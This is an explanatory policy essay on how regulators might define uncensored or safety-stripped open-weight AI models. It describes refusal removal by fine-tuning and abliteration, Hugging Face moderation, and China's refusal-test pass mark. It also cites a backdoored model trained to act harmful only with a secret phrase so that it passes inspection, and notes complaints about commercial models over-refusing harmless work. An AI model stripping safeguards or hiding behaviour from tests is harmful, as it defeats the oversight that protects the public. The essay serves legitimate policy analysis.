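# Can regulation define an uncensored or safety-stripped AI model?

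## Refusal, its removal, and what a legal definition needs

An uncensored AI model, in the loosest sense, is a language model that answers requests most commercial chatbots refuse. Some models do this from the start. Others began as ordinary chat models trained to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions or working malware, and someone later deliberately removed or reduced that refusal. The narrower term "safety-stripped" covers only this second group. Public websites host thousands of safety-stripped models, free to download, and in late April 2026 members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of what such models will answer, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. A law that restricts these models, or puts duties on the people who make and spread them, has to define which models it covers. Much of the difficulty in defining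 them comes from how models learn to refuse.

### Weights, trained refusal and filters

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it and change its weights. Some companies keep the file to themselves and let customers use the model only through a website or a paid connection. Others, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Publication cannot be undone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, points out that a hosting site can delete its own copy of a model but not the copies other people have saved.

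Developers usually train a model to refuse requests late in its development. In the main training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model continues text but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation, and refuse some requests. In the usual technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights so that well-rated answers become more likely. If the raters score a refusal above a recipe for a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse such requests, but it retains the chemistry it learned in the main training.

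A filter is a program separate from the model that checks the user's request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. When a company runs the model on its own servers, the user cannot change the filter or the weights. A user who downloads the model can choose not to run the filter. Against a malicious user, an open-weight model's only safeguard is therefore its trained refusal, which is stored in the downloaded weights, which the user can edit.

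### How refusal comes out, and what it costs

Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, can undo safety training. Businesses routinely fine-tune models for legitimate purposes, such as drafting contracts or writing up medical notes. But if the examples show the model complying with requests it used to refuse, it quickly learns to comply with harmful requests too, including ones that weren't in the examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) points out that a hundred or fewer harmful examples largely cancelled the effect of safety training that had used thousands or even millions of data points.

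Activation editing can remove refusal without retraining. It changes a model's internal signals, the long lists of numbers that the weights generate at each step as the model works on a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in chat models depends on one pattern in those signals. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When they added it, the models began refusing harmless requests too. A lasting change to the weights can have the same effect as suppressing the pattern, and is popularly called "abliteration" when it targets refusal.

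The published costs of removing a model's refusals range from a few cents to about $200. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 and used ten examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service and never had the model's weights. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. The main change since then is that removal takes less skill. According to the law firm Akerman, a *Financial Times* journalist removed the safety training of Meta's Llama 3.3 in May 2026 in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. The head of an AI security company told NPR that this work once required a senior data scientist and can now be done with a $400 laptop.

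Most of a model's ability survives when refusal is suppressed. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions before and after suppressing refusal. The largest drop was from 74.7% to 72.6% correct, and four of the six models scored marginally higher. That is roughly what one would expect if refusal is a late addition to knowledge the model already had. But in models that reason at length before answering, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that refusal was harder to separate from general ability, though suppressing the refusal pattern still raised compliance with harmful requests in all four models tested.

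Removing refusals can also change how a model makes unrelated decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested models from two families on a decision task that contained nothing to refuse, and the unedited versions refused none of 10,800 decisions. The edited versions decided differently. Both families became more optimistic, while expressed confidence rose in one and fell in the other. A statute that described a stripped model as the original minus its refusals would therefore be slightly inaccurate, though close to the truth.

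Stripping makes models refuse unsafe requests less often, but it doesn't take them from always refusing to never refusing. Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to a selection of modified models and to unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. A legal line would have to fall somewhere between the two groups.

### Refusal lost by accident

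In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can make a model give more harmful answers even when nobody is trying to remove its safety training, which is a harder problem for a lawmaker than their better-known twenty-cent attack. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of harmless instructions and answers. Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering what Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A second harmless collection produced smaller rises. The researchers suggested that the models may forget some of their safety training as they learn something new, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training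 for harmlessness.

Both models are long obsolete, but the effect persists. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to cause it. Even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety training, the models answered more than 52% of harmful test requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning has become routine for ordinary users, and that most well-meaning developers probably do not know that the model they deploy refuses less than the one they started from.

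### Six models and a loose word

Six example models, all of them kinds that exist or easily could, show how little the word "uncensored" settles.

1. A base model, fresh from its main training, that never learned to refuse.
2. A chat model that someone has edited to refuse nothing.
3. A chat model that lost many of its refusals by accident, when a company fine-tuned it on harmless material.
4. A Chinese chat model that someone has retrained only so that it answers political questions.
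5. A compressed copy of model 2, with the same weights stored less precisely so that it runs on an ordinary computer, posted by someone who changed nothing else.
6. Model 2 again, sold as an online service behind the seller's own filters.

Everyone would call model 2 uncensored. Agreement ends about there.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of stripped models and the people who distribute them, reserves "uncensoring" for techniques that intentionally remove refusal trained into the weights. That excludes the base model, model 1, because nobody removed anything from it. But *AISA* (2026), a paper on defending models against manipulation, uses "uncensored" for models that its researchers had fine-tuned to be helpful without any safety material, and describes them as "minimal alignment rather than active safety removal". On that usage the absence of refusal is enough,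 and model 1 seems similar to the models in that paper.

The assumption that a base model has no refusal training may not last. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web texts into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why, and including these in the model's main training. A base model made that way would already have learned to refuse, and someone could remove that behavior.

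Whether model 3, the accidental case, counts as uncensored depends on whether the word refers to behavior or intent. Its answers make it partly uncensored, but nobody meant to make anything other than an ordinary business product. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high school students whose maker trusted the original model's safety training and never checked whether it still worked.

Model 4 has real counterparts, which their makers call "uncensored". The AI company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to remove what it calls Chinese Communist Party censorship, and the model card of Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the result as "uncensored". According to *R1dacted* (2025), the retraining used 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. In July 2026, Multiverse Computing followed with two more Chinese models. Its announcement, *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored*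 (2026), distinguishes this from removing safety restrictions with the slogan "uncensored, not jailbroken". The announcement promises full answers "on any topic", but a few lines earlier it says that the restrictions on harmful topics remain, which is presumably the accurate statement.

The same announcement describes Llama 3.3 as "uncensored by default" because it answers political questions freely. The *Financial Times* made news by removing the guardrails from that same model. The firm, which has Chinese political topics in mind, considers the unmodified model uncensored, while the newspaper, thinking about biological weapons, considers it safely guarded.

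Someone who posts a compressed copy of a model has changed only its format. 10a Labs distinguishes these reposters from the people who strip models and finds that they are mostly different people. But compression can itself change what a model refuses. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the uncompressed one refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's own paid service had been running the compressed copy. So a model sold as "decensored" was refusing questions about Tiananmen Square, apparently without anyone having intended it. Although refusal increased in this case, the result shows that a copy of model 2 may not behave like model 2.

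Whether model 6 counts as uncensored depends on whether the definition considers only the weights or also the filters around them. 10a Labs considers the weights and expressly excludes external filters, so the model is uncensored under its definition whatever filters the seller adds. A customer whose requests keep getting blocked would find that description strange. 10a Labs also reports a real commercial example, in which Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from a hobbyist developer and charges for access to it.

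To count uncensored models, Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words including "uncensored", "unlock", "freed" and "roleplay". This is a reasonable way to map a subculture, but as a legal test it would cover a storytelling model that still refuses everything it was trained to refuse.

### Four demands on a definition

A statute therefore has to supply its own definition. To be workable, the definition must let people know in advance whether it applies to them, and let officials prove that it does. It must also cover what is dangerous and nothing else, and identify someone against whom the law can be enforced.

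Advance knowledge is hardest on the company behind model 3. If the definition turns on what a model answers, that company can fall under it without the least suspicion, and Fraser and colleagues' remark about unaware developers suggests that many would. It could test its model first, but only if the law had said which test and which score. A definition that turns on the intention to remove refusal gives the company the notice it needs, since people generally know what they set out to do. The price is that model 3 stays in circulation, answering harmful requests, with no rule attached to it. (A criminal law whose reach people cannot foresee also risks falling in court for vagueness.)

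Proof is difficult for a different reason. An official who downloads a suspect model has a file of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it whether the model refuses requests. The official can run the model and see what it answers, but the results are less consistent than a court would want. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variance in safety scores after seemingly inconsequential changes to fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about how fine-tuning affects a model can depend on the test questions and the grader. A defendant's expert could challenge the test results with little more than these findings.

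Refusal tests are even less reliable when a developer deliberately evades them. Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless the user added a secret phrase. On the ordinary test, its answers received the highest harmfulness rating 4.2% of the time, so an inspector who didn't know the phrase would have passed it. With the phrase added, the figure was 63.3%.

The alternative is to prove what someone did to the model, or why they did it. That requires evidence about the person and the model's history, and the model file may contain no such evidence.

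A legal definition also has to cover the right models, and refusal is only partly related to danger. A weak model that refuses nothing may know too little to help anyone do harm, and some official releases refuse very little. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a chat model tested as its developer released it, complied with about 70% of a benchmark's harmful requests. Sokhansanj's stripped models averaged 74.1%. The two studies used different questions, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but they are close enough to count against a rule that bans stripped models and ignores the Mistral release. A rule against every model that answers such questions would cover that release, and probably the base model as well.

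Stripped models also have legitimate uses. People interviewed by NPR mentioned cybersecurity research, catching criminals, and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks. The developer of a popular removal tool, also quoted by NPR, argues that "a very small set of entities" now decides what an AI system may say, and that unrestricted models should not belong only to the powerful. A definition based on the model alone does not distinguish a police analyst from a bomber, and Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so reliably once weights are public. Model 4 is the easier case. A law aimed at weapons and malware has no reason to cover a model that discusses Tiananmen Square, but a carelessly drafted ban on "removing restrictions" would cover it.

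Finally, the law needs someone to hold accountable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that open-weight models spread across borders and "resist single-developer control". The original developer is usually a known company, but it did not strip the model and cannot take the weights back. Qi and colleagues asked in 2023 who would be liable when one party builds in safety mechanisms and another removes them, on purpose or by accident. They thought it unclear whether current law would hold anyone liable, and warned that the fine-tuning might break the causal link to the original developer. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues still call accountability unclear.

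The person who edited model 2 is the obvious one to hold responsible, but may be known only by an account name and live in another country. Whoever posted the compressed copy removed no refusals, but that copy is the one that runs on an ordinary computer. The seller of model 6 is much easier to find because they have a website, a payment system and customers. The seller is also the only one handling the stripped model who has put a filter in front of it.

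## Hugging Face: labels, stated purposes and copies

Most of the stripped models that people download come from Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists store and share AI models. It held more than two million models in September 2025, far too many to test. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, estimates that installing one model takes ten minutes or more. At ten minutes each, installing the 700,000 models on the site in mid-2024 would take a single machine about 13 years. So the host and everyone who has tried to count stripped models there rely mainly on what uploaders write: the model's name, tags and description page, or model card.

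A law could likewise define a stripped model as one whose maker labels it that way or offers it for a forbidden purpose. Either rule would be easy to apply, and makers would know in advance whether it covered their models. Hugging Face has in effect been trying this approach, and the results are not encouraging.

### Four counts of one website

10a Labs published the most detailed count in September 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 words and phrases, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and added everything uploaded by 15 known prolific producers, for a total of 17,727 repositories. A repository is one uploader's page for a model, so the same weights can appear in several. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5 as a classifier, which rejected 30% of the repositories as false hits and kept 12,360: 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (which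 blend a stripped model with others) and 178 datasets that it classed as malicious.

10a Labs says it did not check GPT-5's sorting by hand, or measure how many of the kept repositories were mistakes or how many stripped models the classifier missed. For 21% of the originals, the repository's description did not indicate how the refusals had been removed. Still, even on a quick reading, GPT-5 rejected nearly a third of the search results as something other than stripped models.

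Sokhansanj's study had no such second step. Its 8,608 repositories, collected up to September 2025, are those that matched a word list that included "roleplay", after Sokhansanj removed programs of the wrong type, such as image generators and speech recognizers. Sokhansanj kept doubtful cases and ran only 20 of the models.

Lin and colleagues tried to classify unlabeled models by looking at the models and datasets linked to them. Many model cards list the model the uploader started from and the datasets used in training. The researchers mapped 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets linked by these declared relationships, marked some of them as censored or uncensored, and trained a program to classify the rest. One card, for example, said nothing about safety but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material, so the researchers could infer that the model was uncensored. In all, the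 program classified 11,598 models as uncensored.

The program sorted 99% of the models in its answer key correctly, against 74% for a keyword search. But the uncensored half of the answer key also came from labels, since it consisted of models that a directory had listed as uncensored or that carried the tag "uncensored" on Hugging Face. The researchers ran 84 models themselves and judged all of them uncensored, which is better evidence.

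Lin and colleagues count any model without adequate filters and ethical safeguards as uncensored, whether or not anyone removed them, which is a problem for lawmakers. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that had no safeguards to strip. The next two are Mistral's own chat models, exactly as the company released them. The model with the second most "likes" from users is R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to answer questions about Chinese politics.

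The simplest method is to count tags. In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Some of that rise may reflect a change in wording, since uploaders who once wrote "uncensored" could have switched to the newer term. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that by July the site had more than 6,500 models with at least one of three such tags. A wider search two months later should have found far more models than NPR reported, so the two counts probably weren't made the same way.

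Applied to the awkward cases among the six example models, the four methods come apart:

| Who counted | Number | Base model (1) | Refusals lost by accident (3) | Retrained on Chinese politics (4) | Compressed copy (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 12,360, including 3,471 originals | No | No | Unclear | Yes, counted separately |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Rarely | No | Yes, if its page has the word "uncensored" | Yes, if it keeps the label |
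| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| NPR | Over 6,000 | No | No | No | Yes, if it keeps the tag |

Only the figure of 3,471 is an attempt to count the models that someone has deliberately stripped, and it is less than a third of the number that Lin and colleagues got from the same website. None of the methods is likely to find model 3, the company chatbot that lost its refusals by accident, because its makers have no reason to write the telltale words.

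### A policy about purposes

Hugging Face's content policy does not forbid removing a model's refusals. According to the archived text in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, it forbids, among other things, content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Stokel-Walker points out that someone who strips a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it to do any of these things.

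The clause on malicious code is an odd fit for model weights, because a file of weights doesn't attempt anything. If the clause covers every model that will write malware on request, it covers most stripped models and probably many official releases. If it covers only models made to write malware, a moderator needs evidence of that purpose, which on a site that stores weights is usually the model's name and description.

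Lin and colleagues read the policy broadly and treat uploading an uncensored model as a violation. Thousands of such models remain on the site, so Hugging Face either disagrees or isn't enforcing its own rule. Lin and colleagues also report that Hugging Face had identified 16.5% of the models on their list as violations, because those models carried the label "Not For All Audiences". That looks like a misreading of the label. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes it as an "audience-guiding" tag, meant to spare people violent and sexual material they didn't ask for. The label doesn't affect whether a model may stay on the site.

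One clause in the policy depends on risk instead of purpose. Before uploading, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Anyone posting a model that refuses nothing would struggle to say what steps they had taken. ConductAtlas lists this as a duty on Australian users, although the sentence it quotes isn't limited to them. The clause doesn't cover hacking, the subject of most of the current argument.

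Hugging Face can delete content or close accounts, and it reserves the right to extend its moderation to new kinds of material as machine learning advances. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no notice period before the company acts. A private website can use rules this loose because the worst it can do to an uploader is ban them. A government would have to clarify the same wording before using it to fine or imprison people.

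Hugging Face relies heavily on its users to flag problems, and Lin and colleagues say it acts against uncensored models only after a report. Evidence on image tools suggests that many harmful ones stay up. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog found that seven of the nine top image tools it examined on the site would undress a woman on a plain request.

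### The October removal, and the name change

GLM-5.3 comes from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that uses the name Z.ai abroad. Zhipu announced the model on August 14, 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company published the weights anyway two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that even the unmodified model lacked meaningful safeguards. They published their analysis through Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu.

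Stripped versions followed, and in early October Hugging Face took down one whose title described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The company did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that model and not others. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the policy by October 21, so Hugging Face presumably acted under the existing wording.

In November the same account still offered a stripped GLM-5.3 under nearly the same title, without the words "for offensive cyber". Users had to accept some conditions before downloading it. Other accounts went on advertising models for attack work, so if Hugging Face was applying a rule about labels, it missed some obvious cases. One of these models was a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose creators said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and programs that secretly record keystrokes.

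Even if it had caught them all, an uploader could delete "for offensive cyber", write "for security research" instead, and post the model again. The weights would be unchanged, so the model would write the same ransomware as before. A rule about stated purposes would now allow it, unless someone could produce other evidence of its purpose, such as the old page, the uploader's messages or an advertisement on another site. The account with two GLM-5.3 listings may already have done this, although the titles alone don't show whether both listings held the same weights.

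A host can calculate a digital fingerprint from a file's contents and use it to block a banned file that someone uploads again under a new name. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. So does compressing the model, which other people routinely do to popular stripped models.

A label rule also penalizes candid uploaders. Someone who describes a model as stripped for attack work loses it, while someone who posts the same weights under a bland name keeps them, and people who download the bland version get no warning of what they have. Stricter enforcement would make the labels less reliable, which would also hurt researchers, since all four counts depend to some degree on uploaders being frank.

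Banning models by label would be worse than banning them by purpose. A ban on "uncensored" models would cover R1 1776 but miss a model stripped of its safeguards to write malware if its maker called it something else. It could also cover a model whose maker exaggerated when calling it uncensored.

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, looks at more than a project's label. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bars projects that promote or suggest using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist content or intimate images of people without their consent. GitHub's moderators examine a project in context and may consider how the author has configured and marketed it. Some older laws on other products also depend on design and marketing. Configuration is harder to disguise than a name. But GitHub's moderators have an easier job than Hugging Face's, because an application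 consists of readable code, with instructions, menus and connections to other software. Hugging Face's moderators have only the model's weights and whatever the uploader chose to write about them.

### A company that removes refusals and keeps two

Some sellers advertise their models' lack of refusals. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, named after the popular term for the technique, offers AI that "doesn't say no". According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, it launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3 the month after the original came out. The company promoted it for "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work" that other models refuse. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Yet a spokesperson told Gizmodo that Abliteration's models won't write descriptions of child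 sexual abuse material or self-harm.

This is close to model 6, the stripped model sold as a service behind the seller's own filters. Abliteration's customers face the same two limits whether a filter or the weights themselves do the blocking.

Because of those limits, Abliteration's product would fall outside a statute that defined an uncensored model as one that refuses nothing. Any other seller could escape the statute by blocking one subject that no customer wanted. If the statute instead covered models whose trained refusals someone had removed, it would cover the product despite the blocking. Under a test of purpose, both sides would quote the same advertisement, because "offensive cyber" describes a criminal's work and a hired tester's work equally well.

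The company also says on its website that, apart from the refusals, "everything else is left alone". *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* gives some reason to doubt that, because it found changed decisions in two other model families.

No federal rule stopped Abliteration. The Trump administration's framework for checking new models before release is voluntary, applies to the biggest American developers and exempts open-source models, according to Gizmodo. Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "alarming" that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

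### The case for stripped models, and the reply

Abliteration seems to target developers who are tired of needless refusals, and those developers have a real grievance. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused to answer harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack material, and these models too refused. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, a guide on the company's site, Boudier (2026) advises security teams to have an open model ready on their own machines. This is good evidence that defenders need a model that will analyze malware, but weaker evidence that they need a safety-stripped one, since an unmodified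 open model that refuses less often may be enough.

The makers of stripped models usually defend them on broader grounds. The developer of a popular removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". The same developer compared AI to a search engine when speaking to NPR, and said that criminals use it because it is a tool and criminals use tools.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research center in Omaha, told NPR that encouragement from stripped models is a bigger worry than the information they provide. Some keep the bubbly manner of the chatbot they came from and will tell a user that building a bomb is a great idea, which a search engine doesn't do. Hunter thinks this could push someone with no other company down a darker path.

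Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes a different objection. He concedes that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but says that isn't the same as handing out finished ones to everybody. The difference is smaller now that a cheap laptop is enough to strip a model, but it still exists, and the 10a Labs census provides some evidence for this. New GitHub applications using stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began when ready-to-run copies became easy to install, months before new software made the stripping itself much easier. Convenience therefore seems to matter, and a host that made stripped models less convenient to get would probably reduce their use somewhat.

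It is hard to say how much harm this would prevent. People run these models on their own computers, where nobody can watch, and the public evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. NPR mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended a removal tool to another member planning scam calls. Even Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who traced refusal to a single pattern in a model's signals, described feeling "a bit torn" to Stokel-Walker.

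### Whom enforcement could reach

An agency that pursued the producers of stripped models one at a time would fall further behind every month. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had produced such models, and 61% of them had published exactly one. The 22 most active accounts made 31% of the original stripped models, and about a thousand others made the rest. Before November 2025, producers published about 89 originals a month. After an automated removal tool came out, that rose to about 338, and hundreds of new producers started publishing.

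The people who make and post compressed copies look like a better target, because a few of them post most of the copies. Three accounts were responsible for 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, and the largest alone for 36%. In Sokhansanj's data, collected earlier, five accounts also served 60.6% of all the downloads that the site had tracked. A host could quickly remove a large part of what people use by closing a handful of accounts.

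A law based on intent would be hard to apply to these same accounts. The largest runs a public request system, with some 3,000 discussions, where users ask for models to be compressed. Stripped models make up about 80% of its output, so its operators almost certainly know about them. Another of the three has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, only 6% of them stripped. It is a format-conversion service, and stripped models are incidental to it. A rule based on labels would at least give its operator something to check, but only as long as producers kept labeling their models.

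Closing accounts also has a limited effect, because deleting an original model leaves other people's copies in place. Each original has on average 2.4 compressed copies, most of them under other accounts. Others had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. One of the three big copying accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, since 10a Labs collected the data. 10a Labs says that copies of the 936 models the account had posted continue to circulate.

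Other websites hold copies too. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms. In the 10a Labs census, the instructions for 43% of applications mention Ollama, a separate registry of ready-to-run models, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Copies also move to Hugging Face from other sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after Civitai, a site for image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people, users reposted thousands of them on Hugging Face.

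Some enthusiasts are already preparing for takedowns. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members' archive that spreads copies of open-weight models among its users so that the models will outlast the sites hosting them. At the end of November 2026, 23 of its 33 entries were stripped models. The originals were all still on Hugging Face the next day.

Sellers are easier to find, and there are now more of them. In October 2025, Sokhansanj looked through 529 models offered by OpenRouter, a large reseller of access to AI models, and found only one uncensored model. Abliteration and Venice.ai now openly sell access to uncensored models. A regulator could order either company to filter its service, but the order would not affect any copies hosted elsewhere. The model that Venice commissioned is also on Hugging Face, where other users have posted 73 repackaged versions.

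Applications offer the best evidence of purpose. 10a Labs classified 1,643 of them on GitHub and judged 411, or 25%, to be explicitly malicious, meaning that they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or other content that exploits the missing safeguards. The developers of these malicious applications used stripped models already in circulation, not specially made ones, and added the criminal part through instructions, connections to other tools, and menus. Venice's service and the model it commissioned appear in 77 projects. No label on the model could be right for all of them, because they include chatbots, coding assistants and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot that its makers marketed on underground forums.

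An investigator could tell what a malware generator was for by reading its code, whatever its developer called it. Reading the code wouldn't reveal the purpose of most applications on the list. 10a Labs classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning their functions could serve honest or criminal ends. They include many document-processing tools, whose developers may just have wanted a program that wouldn't refuse to continue halfway through a file.

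## Refusal tests: China's pass mark and trials of stripped models

Officials can test a model by giving it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. A law could then define an uncensored model as one that refuses less than a fixed share of a set of requests. Renaming a model would not change its score. China already has a pass mark of this kind, 95%, for chatbots and other AI services offered to the public.

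### How the Chinese test works

The figure comes from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, builds on that document and keeps the same numbers for refusal. It took effect in November 2025.

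A company that offers an AI service writes two banks of questions, at least 500 that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. For the test, it draws at least 300 at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. Without the second limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse everything.

The company must also test its model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn from a third bank. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of 31 listed kinds of unacceptable content. For this test, the 2025 standard counts only the model's output before any further processing. Model 6, the stripped model sold behind the seller's own filters, would therefore probably fail, even if the filters kept every harmful answer from customers.

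Companies can run these tests themselves or hire someone else. For an in-house test, TC260 requires signatures from the company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager who checked its legality. The company submits the report when it registers its service. The refusal figure is closer to a benchmark for officials than to a test of whether a model is lawful. A company that misses a mark can admit this, explain why and set out how it plans to improve. The 2025 standard also puts the 95% and 5% figures in an appendix headed "for reference", although the 90% figure for content is in the main text.

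Both documents apply to organizations and individuals that provide AI services to the public, such as through a chat window or a programming interface. Someone who posts a file of weights for others to run isn't obviously providing a service, so most uploaders on Hugging Face would probably fall outside the rules even if they lived in China. For models that run on a user's own device, the 2025 version requires the provider to install a module that checks output against keyword lists and keeps logs. A person who downloads a stripped model and runs it at home has no provider to do this. According to Sokhansanj, the government separately regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a model-hosting site similar to Hugging Face.

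TC260's rules can reach sellers. They require a company that builds its service on another developer's model to use one that the authorities have on file, which would rule out model 6 before anyone tested its refusals.

### Whose list of forbidden questions

The forbidden bank has to cover 17 of the 31 kinds of content, with at least 20 questions on each. Eight of the 17 fall under socialist core values, including inciting people to subvert state power, harming the country's image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. The other nine concern discrimination. The list of 31 doesn't include malware or weapons by name. TC260 mentions both in its general provisions as dangers that companies should watch for, and a broad category such as endangering national security could cover a request for ransomware. But a company could meet the minimum without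 including any such request.

Perplexity's R1 1776, the DeepSeek model retrained in 2025 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, would very likely fail a test written to these rules. On a test about nerve agents and ransomware it should score about the same as the DeepSeek model it came from, provided the retraining changed nothing else. The reverse case is also possible. Someone could retrain a chat model to write ransomware, leave its political refusals alone, and pass the Chinese test comfortably. Whether a model counts as uncensored under a refusal test depends on who wrote the questions. (DeepSeek was among the companies that drafted the 2025 standard.)

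The bank of permitted questions must include some about China's political system, image, history and national heroes, and the model has to answer them, so a company can't just block the whole subject of politics. It has to separate a question about history from one that harms the country's image. Reasonable people would often disagree about which is which, and the Chinese rules leave that decision to the company taking the test.

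Sokhansanj wrote 50 test requests, some about conduct that EU rules address, some about conduct that Chinese rules address, and the rest general. None were written for the United States, which had no relevant federal rules at the time. Modified versions of DeepSeek's models complied with 80% of the EU requests, 74% of the Chinese ones and 50% of the general ones. Each group had too few questions for the exact figures to mean much, but a gap of 30 points is hard to explain by chance alone. Even unmodified Chinese models often answered requests that China's rules on social stability and deepfakes would forbid, though less often than unmodified Western models did.

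A legislature that wanted a refusal test would have to list what a model must refuse, and that choice would largely determine which models count as uncensored. A test limited to weapons, malware and child sexual abuse would not count R1 1776 as uncensored, but it would still cover most of what worries people about stripped models.

### Three hundred questions and a little luck

Even with an agreed list, a test on 300 questions leaves a lot to chance. To pass, a model has to refuse at least 285 of them, so it can answer at most 15. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions in the long run should fail, and on average it will answer 21 out of 300. But the number varies from one set of questions to the next, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 4.4. Adding up the binomial probabilities of every result from 0 to 15 gives this model a 10% chance of passing. A model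 that refuses exactly 95%, and so meets the standard, fails 43% of the time.

A company that runs its own test can also repeat it with a new sample of questions. TC260's sampling rules set a minimum number of questions but no maximum number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance of passing each attempt has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven attempts.

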